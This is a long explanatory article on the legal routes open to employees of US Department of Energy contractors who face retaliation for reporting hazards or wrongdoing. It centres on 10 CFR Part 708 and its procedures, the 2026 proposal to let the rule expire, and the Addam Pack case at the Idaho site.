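# Whistleblower protections for employees of Department of Energy contractors

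## Contractor-run federal sites and the gap in whistleblower law

US federal whistleblower rules forbid the companies and universities that run Department of Energy (DOE) sites from punishing staff who report danger, lawbreaking or waste. The DOE is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, for cleaning up contamination from weapons production, and for 17 national laboratories. Contractors operate many of the government-owned facilities and carry out most of the cleanup, energy research, testing and production, according to the department's *Agency Financial Report* (2025).

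Those contractors' workers are not federal employees, so the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the main federal whistleblower law, does not protect them. Congress and DOE have filled the gap piecemeal. An employee who loses a job after reporting a hazard may have up to four ways to seek a remedy, each with its own rules on who can use it, where to file and by when.

### How a contractor-run site works

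At a contractor-run site (officially "government-owned, contractor-operated"), the government owns or leases the land, buildings and equipment. A company, university or joint venture, called the operating contractor (officially the "management and operating contractor"), holds the main contract to run the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* defines this contract as one for "the operation, maintenance, or support" of a research, development, production or testing establishment that works wholly or mainly on DOE's programmes. The operating contractor hires the scientists, technicians and clerks, sets their pay, writes their appraisals and can dismiss them.

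DOE supervises its contractors through programme offices at headquarters and field offices responsible for particular sites. The programme offices set the mission and the budget. The Office of Environmental Management does this for cleanup, for instance, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, does it for weapons. The field offices handle day-to-day supervision and in practice can matter more than headquarters. *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, described sites that took direction on cybersecurity from their field office but not from DOE's chief information officer. Some site officials had resisted the chief information officer's requirements as "unfunded mandates".

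The National Nuclear Security Administration wants a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make 50 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, every year. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions has been responsible for the project, and the company's 2023 performance evaluation recorded that it had failed to keep to the project's baseline. The government can grade the company, withhold fees or, as a last resort, end the contract, but it does not manage the company's engineers, who work for a private employer.

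An operating contractor might hire a construction firm, which hires an electrical firm, which takes on workers from a staffing agency. DOE has signed a contract only with the operating contractor, and an electrician three tiers down may work for a firm that nobody at the DOE field office has dealt with. DOE's own regulation against retaliation by its contractors, 10 CFR Part 708 (hereafter Part 708), covers such workers by defining "contractor" to include a party to a subcontract, provided the work relates directly to activities at a DOE-owned or DOE-leased facility. It also lists "any higher tier contractor" among the proper recipients of a report. The electrician can therefore bypass an unreceptive employer, report a wiring concern to the construction firm or the operating contractor, and still be protected.

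DOE has few federal staff compared with the contractor workforce they supervise, and their number is falling. The Inspector General put the federal workforce at 15,705 before it lost more than 3,500 people during 2025, mostly through resignation programmes and retirements. That leaves about 12,200 at most. The Department of Energy's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) says that contractor employees "far outnumber" DOE's own but gives no count. DOE's annual budget gives a better sense of the proportion, since the Inspector General reports that upwards of 90 percent of it goes on contracts.

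The cleanup programme has lost a larger share of its federal staff than the department as a whole. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO*, a news item on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the investigative arm of Congress), reports that the Office of Environmental Management had 1,272 federal staff in fiscal year 2023 and 856 two years later. In 2023 the office estimated that it needed 1,515. These staff oversee the contractors that manage some 90 million gallons of radioactive tank waste at Hanford in Washington State, at Savannah River and in Idaho. The office has since proposed a staff of 950, so it does not plan to return to the 2023 level. With fewer federal staff to notice problems, DOE depends more on contractor employees to report them.

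### What the Whistleblower Protection Act leaves out

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids federal agencies from retaliating against their own employees. A federal worker who faces retaliation can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order the agency to remedy the harm. Both bodies act on the agency as an employer, so this process does not cover a technician who works for a contractor.

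Suppose two engineers at the same site, one employed by DOE and one by the operating contractor, each report the same faulty weld and lose their jobs for it. The federal engineer has a claim under the Act. In the other engineer's case, DOE can insist that the contractor repair the weld, and can penalise the contractor if the fault breaks a nuclear safety rule. But DOE is the contractor's customer and controls only the money and the safety rules. The contractor controls the job, so without some further rule DOE has no ordinary power to reinstate the engineer.

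The contract can make matters worse if the contractor's evaluation depends on meeting a schedule, because the contractor then has a reason to resent a report that stops work. The DOE office that wants the project finished may share some of that resentment. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), an audit of the department's whistleblower protections, notes that federal laws, regulations and DOE policies generally require contractors to maintain an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The contractor owes that duty to the government, but an employee who has already lost a salary needs a way to enforce it personally.

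DOE said it created Part 708 in 1992 because of this gap. The regulation gives contractor staff protections similar to those in the Whistleblower Protection Act, but DOE can repeal it because it is the department's own rule. In May 2026, DOE issued a rule that would have made Part 708 expire in July 2027 unless extended. It withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, though Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal was still pending.

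### The offices a complainant may meet

Hazard reports and retaliation complaints often go to separate offices. Some of the bodies below can get a hazard fixed but can do nothing about a dismissal.

The DOE field office hears safety concerns as the contractor's supervisor, and its head receives most complaints under Part 708. This can be uncomfortable for employees, since the same office may also be pressing the contractor to finish on time. If a contracting officer at headquarters oversees the contract, the complaint goes instead to the director of DOE's Office of Employee Concerns.

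The Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) is DOE's internal tribunal. It holds hearings on security clearances as well as whistleblower complaints. In a Part 708 case, its investigators gather the facts, and its administrative judges hear the evidence and decide. DOE's *Whistleblower Hearings and Appeals* describes the aim as encouraging contractor employees to disclose unsafe, illegal, fraudulent or wasteful practices and protecting them from reprisals. OHA is separate from the contractor and the field office, but it is part of the department that hired the accused contractor.

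**The Inspector General** audits DOE's programmes, investigates fraud, and runs a hotline open to employees, contractors and the public. Much of the work concerns money, and the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) counted more than $52 million in potential savings from its audits, inspections and investigations in fiscal year 2025. The office also investigates retaliation complaints under 41 U.S.C. 4712 (hereafter Section 4712), which protects employees of most federal contractors and grantees. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) then decides those cases. Staffing and funding may become a problem. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests funding for 237 staff, down from 272 the year before, and a budget of $77.4 million, down from $90 million.

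**The Department of Labor** enforces Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the whistleblower provision for the nuclear industry, which also covers many DOE contractors. Because the department is separate from DOE, an employee who does not trust DOE to judge its own contractors may prefer it.

**The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board** is an independent agency that Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at DOE's defence nuclear sites. It investigates and sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but it does not license facilities and cannot order a company to rehire anyone. A whistleblower can report the hazard itself to the Board. Part 708 protects reports to any government official responsible for overseeing operations at a DOE site, which seems to include the Board's staff.

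### The four routes

The Department of Energy publishes a list of laws, regulations and orders that protect employees who raise concerns. It has thirteen entries, followed by eight more general statutes such as the Clean Air Act. The list is out of date. It cites a version of the employee-concerns order that the department replaced in January 2019, and it omits Section 4712. Most of the entries are workplace safety rules or instructions to managers. For a contractor employee who wants a remedy for retaliation, these four matter most.

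| Route | Whom it covers | Where to file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 708 (10 CFR Part 708) | Staff of DOE contractors and subcontractors whose work relates directly to a DOE-owned or DOE-leased site | DOE field office, or the Office of Employee Concerns for contracts overseen from headquarters | 90 days |
| Section 211 (42 U.S.C. 5851) | Among others, staff of contractors and subcontractors whose liability for a nuclear accident DOE covers | Department of Labor | 180 days |
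| Section 4712 (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Staff of most federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Inspector General | Three years |
| Classified-disclosure statute (section 3164 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000) | DOE and contractor staff who work on the department's defence activities | OHA | None in the statute |

Deadlines alone can determine which options an employee still has. An employee who waits four months, hoping a manager will reverse a demotion, has normally missed the Part 708 deadline but may still be able to file under Section 211 or Section 4712.

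### The two-step burden of proof

Retaliation cases depend on the employer's motive, and the employer holds most of the evidence of it. A manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome employee can usually find another reason to put on record. Part 708 therefore splits the burden of proof between the employee and the employer.

The employee must first prove two things by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning they are more likely true than not. The first is that the employee did something the regulation protects, such as making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger whose content and recipient are both on the regulation's list. The second is that this was a contributing factor in the employer's action, though it need not have been the only or main reason.

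If the employee succeeds, the contractor must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing had the employee kept quiet. Lawyers commonly explain this standard as proof that something is highly probable. OHA was already applying both steps of the test in 1993, in a case brought by an employee named Ronald Sorri. Section 211 and Section 4712 use the same two steps.

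A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the second step. In March, a radiation technician at a waste plant emails her manager to say that an air monitor has not worked for two weeks. In May, the company lays off the three lowest-scoring of its twelve technicians, including her. She produces the email and shows that the manager read it and cut her appraisal score in April. The judge finds it more likely than not that the email played some part in the layoff, so she has met her burden of proof.

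The company now has to show that it would have laid the technician off anyway. If its records show that she already had the lowest score in January, well before the email, and would have been laid off on that score alone, it will probably win. But if it has only the manager's recollection that her work had been slipping, the judge might conclude that there is perhaps a 60 percent chance she would have lost her job anyway. That would be enough for the company in an ordinary civil suit, where the side with the more likely account wins, but it is not enough here, so the technician wins.

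Part 708 defines retaliation as an action that the contractor would not have taken "but for" the disclosure. This is a stricter standard than "contributing factor", but the employee does not have to prove it. The technician has to prove only that her email contributed to the loss of her job. The company must then prove that she would have lost it even without the email, and any serious doubt counts against the company.

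None of this helps an employee whose report falls outside the regulation. If the technician had told only a newspaper about the monitor, her Part 708 case would have failed at the first step, because the regulation does not list journalists as recipients, and the company would never have had to explain the layoff.

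## What Part 708 protects and the authority it rests on

A Part 708 claim can fail before anyone considers the employer's motive, because the regulation limits whose work it covers, what employees can report and to whom, and excludes several kinds of complaint. It also has a weaker legal basis than the other three routes, because DOE wrote it under general powers and Congress never required it.

### Whose work it covers

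According to the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 708 covers employees of a contractor whose work for DOE is "directly related to activities" at a site that DOE owns or leases. The employee need not be at the site in person, so an engineer who designs ventilation for Hanford's waste tanks from a rented office in town would probably qualify. Part 708 defines a contractor as a seller of goods or services under a DOE contract or subcontract, which probably excludes a chemist who studies the same waste in a university's own laboratory on a DOE grant. The chemist could use Section 4712 instead.

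Part 708's coverage is less clear for a machinist at a factory that sells valves to an operating contractor. The factory sells goods under a subcontract, but the regulation does not specify how direct the link to the site must be. An early version of the Department of Energy (DOE) rule let the responsible director accept some complaints outside the usual limits for good cause, but never against a contractor over which DOE had no enforcement authority. The current rule does not give the director that discretion.

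Former employees can file a complaint only if they allege that the contractor ended their employment because of protected conduct. Under that wording, someone who left voluntarily and later received a damaging reference would seem to have no claim. Neither would a job applicant whom a contractor rejected for reporting a hazard elsewhere.

For employees who qualify, prohibited retaliation includes threats, intimidation and coercion as well as dismissal, demotion and pay cuts, so they can complain before they lose their jobs. The regulation also forbids a contractor to punish an employee for a report that someone else, such as a lawyer or colleague, made at the employee's request.

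### What an employee can report

An employee can report fraud, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or gross waste of money. A report of lawbreaking counts if the violation is substantial, and a report of danger counts if the danger to workers or the public is both substantial and specific. The words "substantial" and "gross" are meant to exclude minor complaints. For example, a missing signature on a training form breaks a rule but is probably not a substantial violation.

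Federal-employee law uses most of the same terms and helps define them. The Merit Systems Protection Board, for instance, treats spending as gross waste when it is more than debatable and far out of proportion to any benefit the government could expect. By that standard, an employee could report a contractor for buying a crane for a building it had already demolished, but thinking the contractor should have bought a cheaper crane is only a difference of opinion.

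The employee must "reasonably" believe that the information reveals one of these things, but does not have to be right. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a federal-employee case, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit asked what a disinterested observer would conclude from the facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. Suppose a technician reports that an air monitor is dead, when in fact an engineer had moved its display to another room. If nothing on the monitor showed this, her mistake was reasonable and the report still counts. If a notice on the casing explained it and she did not look, the contractor has a good argument that the report does not count.

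Part 708's test for protected disclosures used to be easier to meet. An old decision by the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals quotes an earlier version of the rule, which protected information that an employee "in good faith" believed to show a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation". A sincere belief was enough, and the violation could be small. DOE appears to have tightened the rule on both points when it revised it in 1999.

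### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

The leading decision on this phrase is another federal-employee case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police and told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. The Interior Department dismissed her. In 2010 the Federal Circuit set out three factors for judging whether a disclosure like hers describes a substantial and specific danger:

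- how likely the harm is
- how soon it might happen
- how serious the consequences would be

The likelihood and timing of a harm mainly affect whether the danger is specific, and its consequences mainly affect whether the danger is substantial. A harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered Chambers's reinstatement in 2011.

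*Chambers* interprets the statute for federal employees, not Part 708. But the two have nearly identical wording, and DOE meant Part 708 to give similar protection, so an OHA judge would have good reason to weigh the same factors.

How these three factors apply to the broken air monitor might depend on where it hangs. If it hangs in a room where workers cut open contaminated pipes every day, the case is strong on all three, because someone could breathe in radioactive dust this week and risk cancer later. If it hangs in a locked store of sealed drums, the danger looks more speculative, because a drum would have to leak while somebody was inside. The technician might still have a claim on other grounds, because leaving the monitor broken could be a substantial violation of DOE's radiation protection rules.

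The Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chambers relied on, refers only to danger to public health or safety, while Part 708 also covers danger to employees. This broader coverage matters at a fenced and remote site, where an accident may injure several workers without affecting the public.

### Who can receive the report

A contractor employee who did what Chambers did would have no Part 708 claim. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects federal employees who speak to the press, unless the law requires the information to stay secret. Part 708 protects reports only to these recipients:

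- a DOE official
- a member of Congress
- another government official responsible for overseeing operations at a DOE site
- the employer
- any higher-tier contractor

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "DOE official" as someone whose duties include managing programmes, or investigating or enforcing rules that concern contractors or the subject of the contract. A facility representative who inspects the work would qualify, but a DOE payroll clerk probably would not.

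The list now includes other government officials. The earlier version quoted in the old OHA decision named only DOE, Congress and the contractors. A state environmental inspector who oversees waste storage at the site would now seem to count.

Part 708 does not protect disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or outside experts, which can leave even a careful employee unprotected. For example, a structural engineer might suspect that a contractor has underestimated the earthquake risk to a waste building, and send the calculations to a university seismologist to check before raising the matter at work. If the contractor fires the engineer for sending them, Part 708 gives no protection, however sound the concern. The engineer would have done better to report the suspicion to a manager first, even without being sure of it.

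If an employee is dismissed after going to both DOE and a newspaper, the report to DOE is still protected, and the employee may be able to prove that it contributed to the dismissal. But the contractor can argue that it would have dismissed the employee for the newspaper interview alone. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and its case would be stronger if it had already enforced a policy on press contact against other staff.

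### Testimony and refusal to work

Part 708 also protects employees who take part in a congressional proceeding or a Part 708 proceeding. A pipefitter who testifies at a colleague's Part 708 hearing is therefore protected without having to show that the testimony revealed any wrongdoing. The clause does not mention Labor Department hearings or lawsuits, so testimony there would have to qualify for protection in some other way.

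An employee can also refuse to take part in work, but under tighter conditions. The employee must believe that the work would break a federal health or safety law, or must have a reasonable fear that it would seriously injure someone. The fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would see a substantial risk of a serious accident, injury or damage to health, or if the employee lacks the training or skills to do the work safely. An office clerk could therefore refuse to enter a radiation area that is safe enough for a trained technician.

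The employee must also take certain steps in order. Suppose that on 1 June a supervisor orders an electrician to work on a panel that the electrician believes is live. The electrician must first ask the employer to remove the danger, for example by cutting the power. If the employer refuses, the electrician can decline the job. The electrician then has until 1 July, the 30th day after declining, to report the danger to one of the permitted recipients and give the reasons for declining. Since the employer is one of those recipients, a written note to the supervisor should be enough.

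The requirement to ask first is easy to miss in an emergency. An OHA decision in case WBH-24-0003 (Department of Energy, 2025) restates it as a condition of protection. An electrician who walks away from a sparking panel without asking first has not met it. It is also unclear what happens if the supervisor never answers, because the regulation requires that the employer "refused" to act. Even then, asking the supervisor to cut the power could count as a protected disclosure, because it tells the employer about a danger.

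The right to refuse covers only health and safety. This clause does not protect an accountant who refuses to sign false timesheets, although Part 708 would protect the accountant for reporting the fraud. Anyone in that position is better off reporting the fraud, preferably in writing, before or when refusing.

### Complaints the regulation excludes

Part 708 excludes some disputes because other laws deal with them, including complaints of discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, age or national origin. For the same reason, it excludes disputes about terms and conditions of employment under the National Labor Relations Act, unless they involve retaliation for protected conduct. It also excludes employees who improperly disclose classified or sensitive information.

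The regulation also excludes a complaint that involves misconduct the employee "deliberately caused" without direction from the employer, or in which the employee "knowingly participated". The first exclusion is easy to justify, since nobody should be able to create a hazard and then claim protection for reporting it. The second is more troubling because, read literally, it could exclude a technician who falsified readings on a manager's orders for six months and then confessed to DOE. That would give the technician, who may be the best witness available, a reason to stay silent.

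The exclusion most likely to affect an ordinary complainant is the bar on pursuing two remedies at once. An employee cannot use Part 708 while pursuing a remedy for the same facts through the Labor Department, the Inspector General, a state law claim or binding arbitration. DOE will dismiss the Part 708 complaint even if the employee filed it first.

Despite the bar, an employee can return to Part 708 in three cases: the other body dismisses the complaint for lack of jurisdiction, the Inspector General makes an initial inquiry and decides not to pursue the case, or the employee exhausts a grievance and arbitration procedure and issues of retaliation remain. A grievance process that does not end in a binding decision never triggers the bar.

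Employees who rely on the Inspector General exception risk missing the 90-day deadline for a Part 708 complaint. The regulation pauses the deadline while another body resolves whether it has jurisdiction, but does not clearly pause it while the Inspector General considers the merits. If the Inspector General takes five months to decline a case, the deadline may have passed. DOE can accept a late complaint for good reason, but does not have to.

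### A regulation without its own statute

No act of Congress requires DOE to have Part 708. The regulation cites provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy Reorganization Act, the Department of Energy Organization Act and the Inspector General Act. These provisions give general powers, such as making rules, protecting health and safety in nuclear work and signing contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) cited the same provisions before DOE rewrote the regulation in 2019, so the legal basis did not change.

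Because DOE relied on its general powers, it could act in 1992 without waiting for Congress and revise the programme when it saw problems. The 1999 revision lasted two decades. In 2019, DOE made an investigation compulsory before any hearing, because employees who skipped it tended to arrive with unfocused cases, to their disadvantage. It also let judges dismiss plainly unfounded complaints early. DOE received one comment on the proposal, which objected that it did not draw attention to the protections in federal statutes and Labor Department rules. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals replied that it did not run those programmes.

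The 2019 revision also added section 708.10, which encouraged the parties to settle disputes through mediation and similar methods. DOE repealed the section six years later because, according to its *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025), the section conferred no rights, no statute required it, and DOE could encourage mediation through guidance instead.

DOE made the repeal as a direct final rule, which lets an agency skip the separate proposal stage for changes it expects nobody to oppose. Three people commented. Bridget Dooling, a professor, argued that DOE had not justified skipping that stage, and an anonymous commenter worried that fewer complainants would learn about mediation. In its second notice of the same title (2025), DOE replied that it had in substance given the public notice and a chance to comment, whatever it called the document. It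 went ahead with the repeal but postponed it from 15 July to 13 August 2025.

The repeal changed little, because DOE must still give the parties contact details for its mediation office when it dismisses a complaint or appoints a judge. But the repeal showed how easily DOE could remove a piece of Part 708, and the next proposal covered the whole regulation.

### The 2026 proposal to let Part 708 expire

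In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered DOE and other agencies to attach expiry dates to regulations issued under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. The order was aimed mainly at energy regulation, but it also applied to the whistleblower programme because Part 708 cites that Act as part of its authority.

DOE responded on 29 May 2026, eight months after the order's deadline, with two documents. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a direct final rule to take effect on 13 July. In case anyone objected, the Department of Energy (2026) also published an identical proposal that would go through the ordinary process. Both covered 28 parts of DOE's regulations, in two groups. DOE left out several other parts issued under the same laws, and gave three on nuclear safety as an example:

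| Parts of DOE's rules | Treatment | DOE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 21 parts, including Part 708 | Expire after one year unless extended | The order's standard period |
| Seven parts on security and personnel | Expire after five years unless extended | They help protect staff, facilities, materials and information |
| Parts 820, 830 and 835 on nuclear safety | No expiry date | They support the government's cover for contractors' nuclear accident liability |

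DOE worried that contractors might not sign contracts if the nuclear safety rules behind their liability coverage could lapse. It did not explain why Part 708, which protects people who report breaches of those rules, should have only a year. DOE gave seven other parts five years because they help protect personnel and facilities, and that reason could apply to Part 708 as well.

Under the proposal, the Secretary of Energy could extend a regulation any number of times, by up to five years each time, by publishing a written finding that an extension was warranted. Amending a regulation would not by itself extend it. DOE would have to invite comments on a regulation's costs and benefits before letting it expire.

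DOE mainly argued that agencies do not review old rules unless something forces them to. It added that energy markets and technology change quickly, and that states such as New Jersey and Indiana already have automatic expiry dates for their rules. This argument is reasonable for an appliance standard but much weaker for Part 708, because a new type of reactor does not change whether a contractor should be able to fire someone for reporting a leak.

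DOE also stressed, correctly, that an expiry date repeals nothing by itself, since it would decide on each regulation later. But DOE must now complete a rulemaking and give reasons to abolish Part 708, whereas with an expiry date Part 708 would lapse unless DOE acted to keep it. DOE would have to review 21 parts within a year, having just lost more than a fifth of its federal staff. Its stated policy is to withdraw any regulation that is neither required by statute nor "critical to the public interest". Since no statute requires Part 708, its survival would depend on the Secretary finding it critical.

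In the E&E News report *DOE moves to sunset 'outdated' regulations*, critics said the plan bypassed public comment and would harm public safety. Fourteen attorneys general, led by California's, raised the most detailed objections. Their *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026) called the rule a repeal "with a delayed effective date" and argued that the shortcut was unlawful because the change was neither routine nor minor. It affected more than 500 regulations, and the White House office that reviews federal rules had classed it as significant. DOE had not explained what each regulation did or what would happen without it, so the public could not comment usefully.

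Their examples were research grants, nuclear waste sites and access to nuclear information. They did not mention Part 708, and said they might comment on individual regulations later. Their letter is therefore good evidence that DOE's process was weak, but they did not argue for keeping the whistleblower programme. Someone would still have to do that if the proposal went ahead.

DOE withdrew the direct final rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it would have taken effect. Foley & Lardner reported that DOE still intended to answer the comments and issue a final rule through the ordinary process, but had set no date. No final rule appears to have followed, so Part 708 remains in force without an expiry date. If DOE did adopt the proposal, Part 708 would expire one year after the final rule took effect, unless the Secretary extended it.

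Other agencies have carried out the same order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) took effect on 8 January 2026, except for one provision that the commission withdrew. Foley & Lardner notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's own version took effect a month earlier. DOE's withdrawal may therefore be only a delay.

Section 211, Section 4712 and the classified-disclosure statute would remain in force if Part 708 ended, because they are acts of Congress, which DOE cannot repeal. But they would not replace Part 708 for everyone. An employee covered by neither Section 211 nor the classified-disclosure statute would depend mainly on Section 4712, and therefore on an Inspector General's office that is planning for fewer staff.

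## How a Part 708 complaint is decided

A Part 708 complaint goes first to the DOE office that supervises the contractor, then to an OHA investigator, and finally to an OHA judge. If everyone keeps to the time limits, the judge rules about nine months after the employee files. Two cases that OHA decided in 2026 took more than 11 and more than 14 months.

### Filing the complaint

An employee whose company has a grievance or arbitration procedure must use it first. The complaint has to state that the procedure has ended, that the employer has none, or that the employee filed a grievance more than 150 days ago and still has no final decision. The 90-day limit for complaining to DOE pauses in the meantime. Someone who files a grievance 30 days after a dismissal therefore has about 60 days left once the grievance ends or the 150 days run out, whichever comes first.

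OHA's guide for complainants without lawyers, *DOE Contractor Employee Protection*, explains that the 90 days start when the employee knew, or reasonably should have known, of the retaliation. If an employee waits a month to open an email announcing a disciplinary letter, the 90 days still start when the email arrives. Each act of retaliation has its own deadline. If a contractor demotes an employee in January and dismisses her in June, a complaint in July will probably be too late for the demotion.

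The complaint needs no special form. The employee must sign it, describe the disclosure and the retaliation, and state that the facts are true and that no other legal claim is under way. OHA also advises employees to give the date, content and recipient of every disclosure.

### The field office's power to dismiss

The field office has 15 days to send the complaint to the employer, which has another 15 days to reply. The employee then has 10 days to answer the reply. OHA first required this last step in a 2016 case brought by Charles MacLeod, and the Department of Energy wrote it into the regulation in 2019.

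The field office can then dismiss the complaint without hearing any witnesses. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this on six grounds:

- the employee filed too late
- the facts alleged would not entitle the employee to anything under Part 708
- the employee has filed a claim elsewhere over the same facts
- the complaint is frivolous or plainly without merit
- later events have settled the matter
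- the employer has formally offered everything that OHA could award

The office usually decides within 20 days of the employer's reply. If it dismisses the complaint, the employee has 10 days to appeal to the director of the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA), who should rule within 30 days. OHA decided *In the Matter of Cara Zosh* (2026), an appeal by a Los Alamos employee, in 27 days.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals has granted at least two of these appeals, one listed in its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for the week of 18 May and the other in its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for the week of 20 July. If the director upholds the dismissal, the employee can petition the Secretary of Energy, who will intervene only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as the discovery of new evidence. The contractor cannot appeal a field office's decision to let a complaint go ahead.

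### Investigation, hearing and appeal

OHA assigns an investigator, usually one of its own lawyers, to every complaint the field office refers. The investigator can enter workplaces, copy records, take sworn statements and demand documents. The investigator's report is due within 60 days, or 90 with an extension, and OHA tells complainants to expect 90. The report identifies the weakest part of the complaint, so an employee without a lawyer knows what evidence to look for next.

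OHA then appoints an administrative judge, who should hold a hearing within 90 days of the report. During discovery, before the hearing, each side can demand documents from the other and send it written questions. The hearing lasts up to three days and takes place in person or by video. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, and the judge can compel them to appear. The judge's decision is due 60 days after the transcript or the closing briefs arrive.

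Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals within 15 days. The director considers legal questions afresh but overturns findings of fact only for clear error, and since 2019 has been unable to gather new evidence. An employee whom the judge did not believe is therefore unlikely to win on appeal. The Secretary of Energy can review the director's decision only in extraordinary circumstances.

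The table adds up the time limits, assuming that everyone uses the full time and nobody gets an extension.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Field office sends the complaint to the employer | 15 days | 15 |
| Employer replies | 15 days | 30 |
| Field office refers the case to OHA | 25 days | 55 |
| Investigator reports | 60 days | 115 |
| Judge holds the hearing | 90 days | 205 |
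| Judge decides | 60 days | 265 |
| Losing side gives notice of appeal | 15 days | 280 |
| Losing side sets out its arguments | 15 days | 295 |
| Other side responds | 20 days | 315 |
| OHA's director decides | 60 days | 375 |
| Either side petitions the Secretary | 30 days | 405 |

The actual total will be higher because the table leaves out the time for typing the transcript and writing closing briefs. The Secretary has no deadline. If the field office dismisses a complaint and OHA reinstates it, the process takes about 40 days longer. A company grievance that never produces a decision can add 150 days before the employee files a complaint.

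DOE can extend any of these deadlines, and neither side can get a decision overturned because DOE was late. But an employee who misses the 90-day filing deadline can lose the case.

### What the employee lacks and what the employee can win

A complainant cannot stay anonymous, because the employer receives a copy of the signed complaint. An employee who still works at the site can expect managers to know about it within a couple of weeks. The investigator can promise confidentiality only to other witnesses.

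DOE does not provide employees with a lawyer. They can bring their own, choose another representative or represent themselves. If they win, OHA can order the employer to repay their reasonable legal and expert fees, but if they lose, they pay those fees themselves. An OHA judge, not a jury, decides both the facts and the law.

An employee who wins can get reinstatement, transfer preference, back pay, costs and any other remedy needed to end the violation and provide relief. In the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals case *In the Matter of Sue Rice Gossett*, for example, a radiation technician at the Portsmouth site asked in 2002 for $85,930.35 in back pay, including interest. Her employer doubted her calculations but did not think they were worth disputing.

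A judge who finds retaliation can also order the employer to reinstate the employee while an appeal is pending. This interim relief cannot include money, so back pay and legal fees have to wait until the appeal is decided, though the employee would presumably earn wages for new work after returning.

Part 708 cases can take a long time to resolve. According to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) in *In the Matter of Robert Burd* (2003), a hearing officer found in 2001 that the contractor at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant had dismissed Burd for making protected disclosures. The officer ordered reinstatement and back pay. The contractor appealed in November 2001, and OHA was still issuing orders in the case in March 2003.

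### Addam Pack's reports at the Idaho site

In September 2024, Addam Pack became a safety manager at Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, a construction subcontractor at DOE's Idaho National Laboratory site. He specialized in industrial hygiene, which deals with workplace health hazards such as dust and noise, and had worked at DOE sites since 2016. Kiewit had hired him to write safety plans for a roofing and siding job on a new building for handling spent nuclear fuel. While he waited for that job to start, he did similar work for the crew putting up the building's frame.

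According to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026), Pack soon noticed workers wearing respirators and looked for the legally required records. He could not find proof that the workers were medically cleared to wear respirators or that anyone had tested the fit. He emailed managers about this on 4 November. On 5 December he reported that Kiewit had no compliant records for any of its workers and recommended that it stop all respirator use until it fixed the problem. Some of the work produced silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease.

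His other concern was noise. Federal construction rules require a hearing conservation programme once a worker's average exposure over eight hours reaches 90 decibels. DOE's worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, applies a stricter industry limit of 85 decibels. Pack told Kiewit that it had to enrol every worker whose exposure was above 85 decibels and test their hearing each year, whatever ear protection they wore.

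Jerome Clark, an industrial hygienist in Kiewit's management, thought the company could take ear protection into account. He warned Rusty Brown, the district safety manager, that the annual cost of Pack's interpretation would be "very significant" and would affect all of Kiewit's construction work. On 14 December, Pack sent both men DOE guidance that supported his view. Brown replied that the site was "not following 851" and told him to stop debating. At the hearing, Brown testified that Part 851 did apply.

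Brown took Pack off the noise sampling. Kiewit hired a consultant to do it and refused to show Pack the results. In early March 2025, managers nevertheless told Pack that he would get a raise. Between 21 and 24 March, he reported everything to the company's outside safety hotline. On 4 April, Kiewit dismissed him for "lack of work". It offered him $5,540 to give up any legal claims, but he did not sign.

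Pack complained to DOE on 27 May, 53 days after his dismissal. He then had trouble finding out who had decided to dismiss him. Kiewit objected to all of his requests in the first round of discovery. In the second round, it called a request for documents identifying the decision-maker too vague to answer, and suggested that lawyer-client privilege might cover them. Judge Kristin Martin overruled these objections on 23 January 2026. Martin (2026) noted in *In the Matter of Addam Pack* that Kiewit had not named the decision-maker in discovery or during OHA's earlier investigation.

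That lends some support to Morgan Lewis, a law firm that questioned the value of the investigation when DOE made it compulsory in 2019. The firm noted that the parties can get evidence through discovery anyway and that the judge need not follow the investigator's report. In Pack's case, the investigation had not established who dismissed him, although the investigator could demand documents.

### Why Kiewit lost

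Martin held a three-day hearing by video in February 2026 and ruled for Pack on 8 May. She accepted five of the seven disclosures he relied on. The other two were a phone call to OHA and a conversation with a Kiewit legal representative, and he had only his own testimony to prove them.

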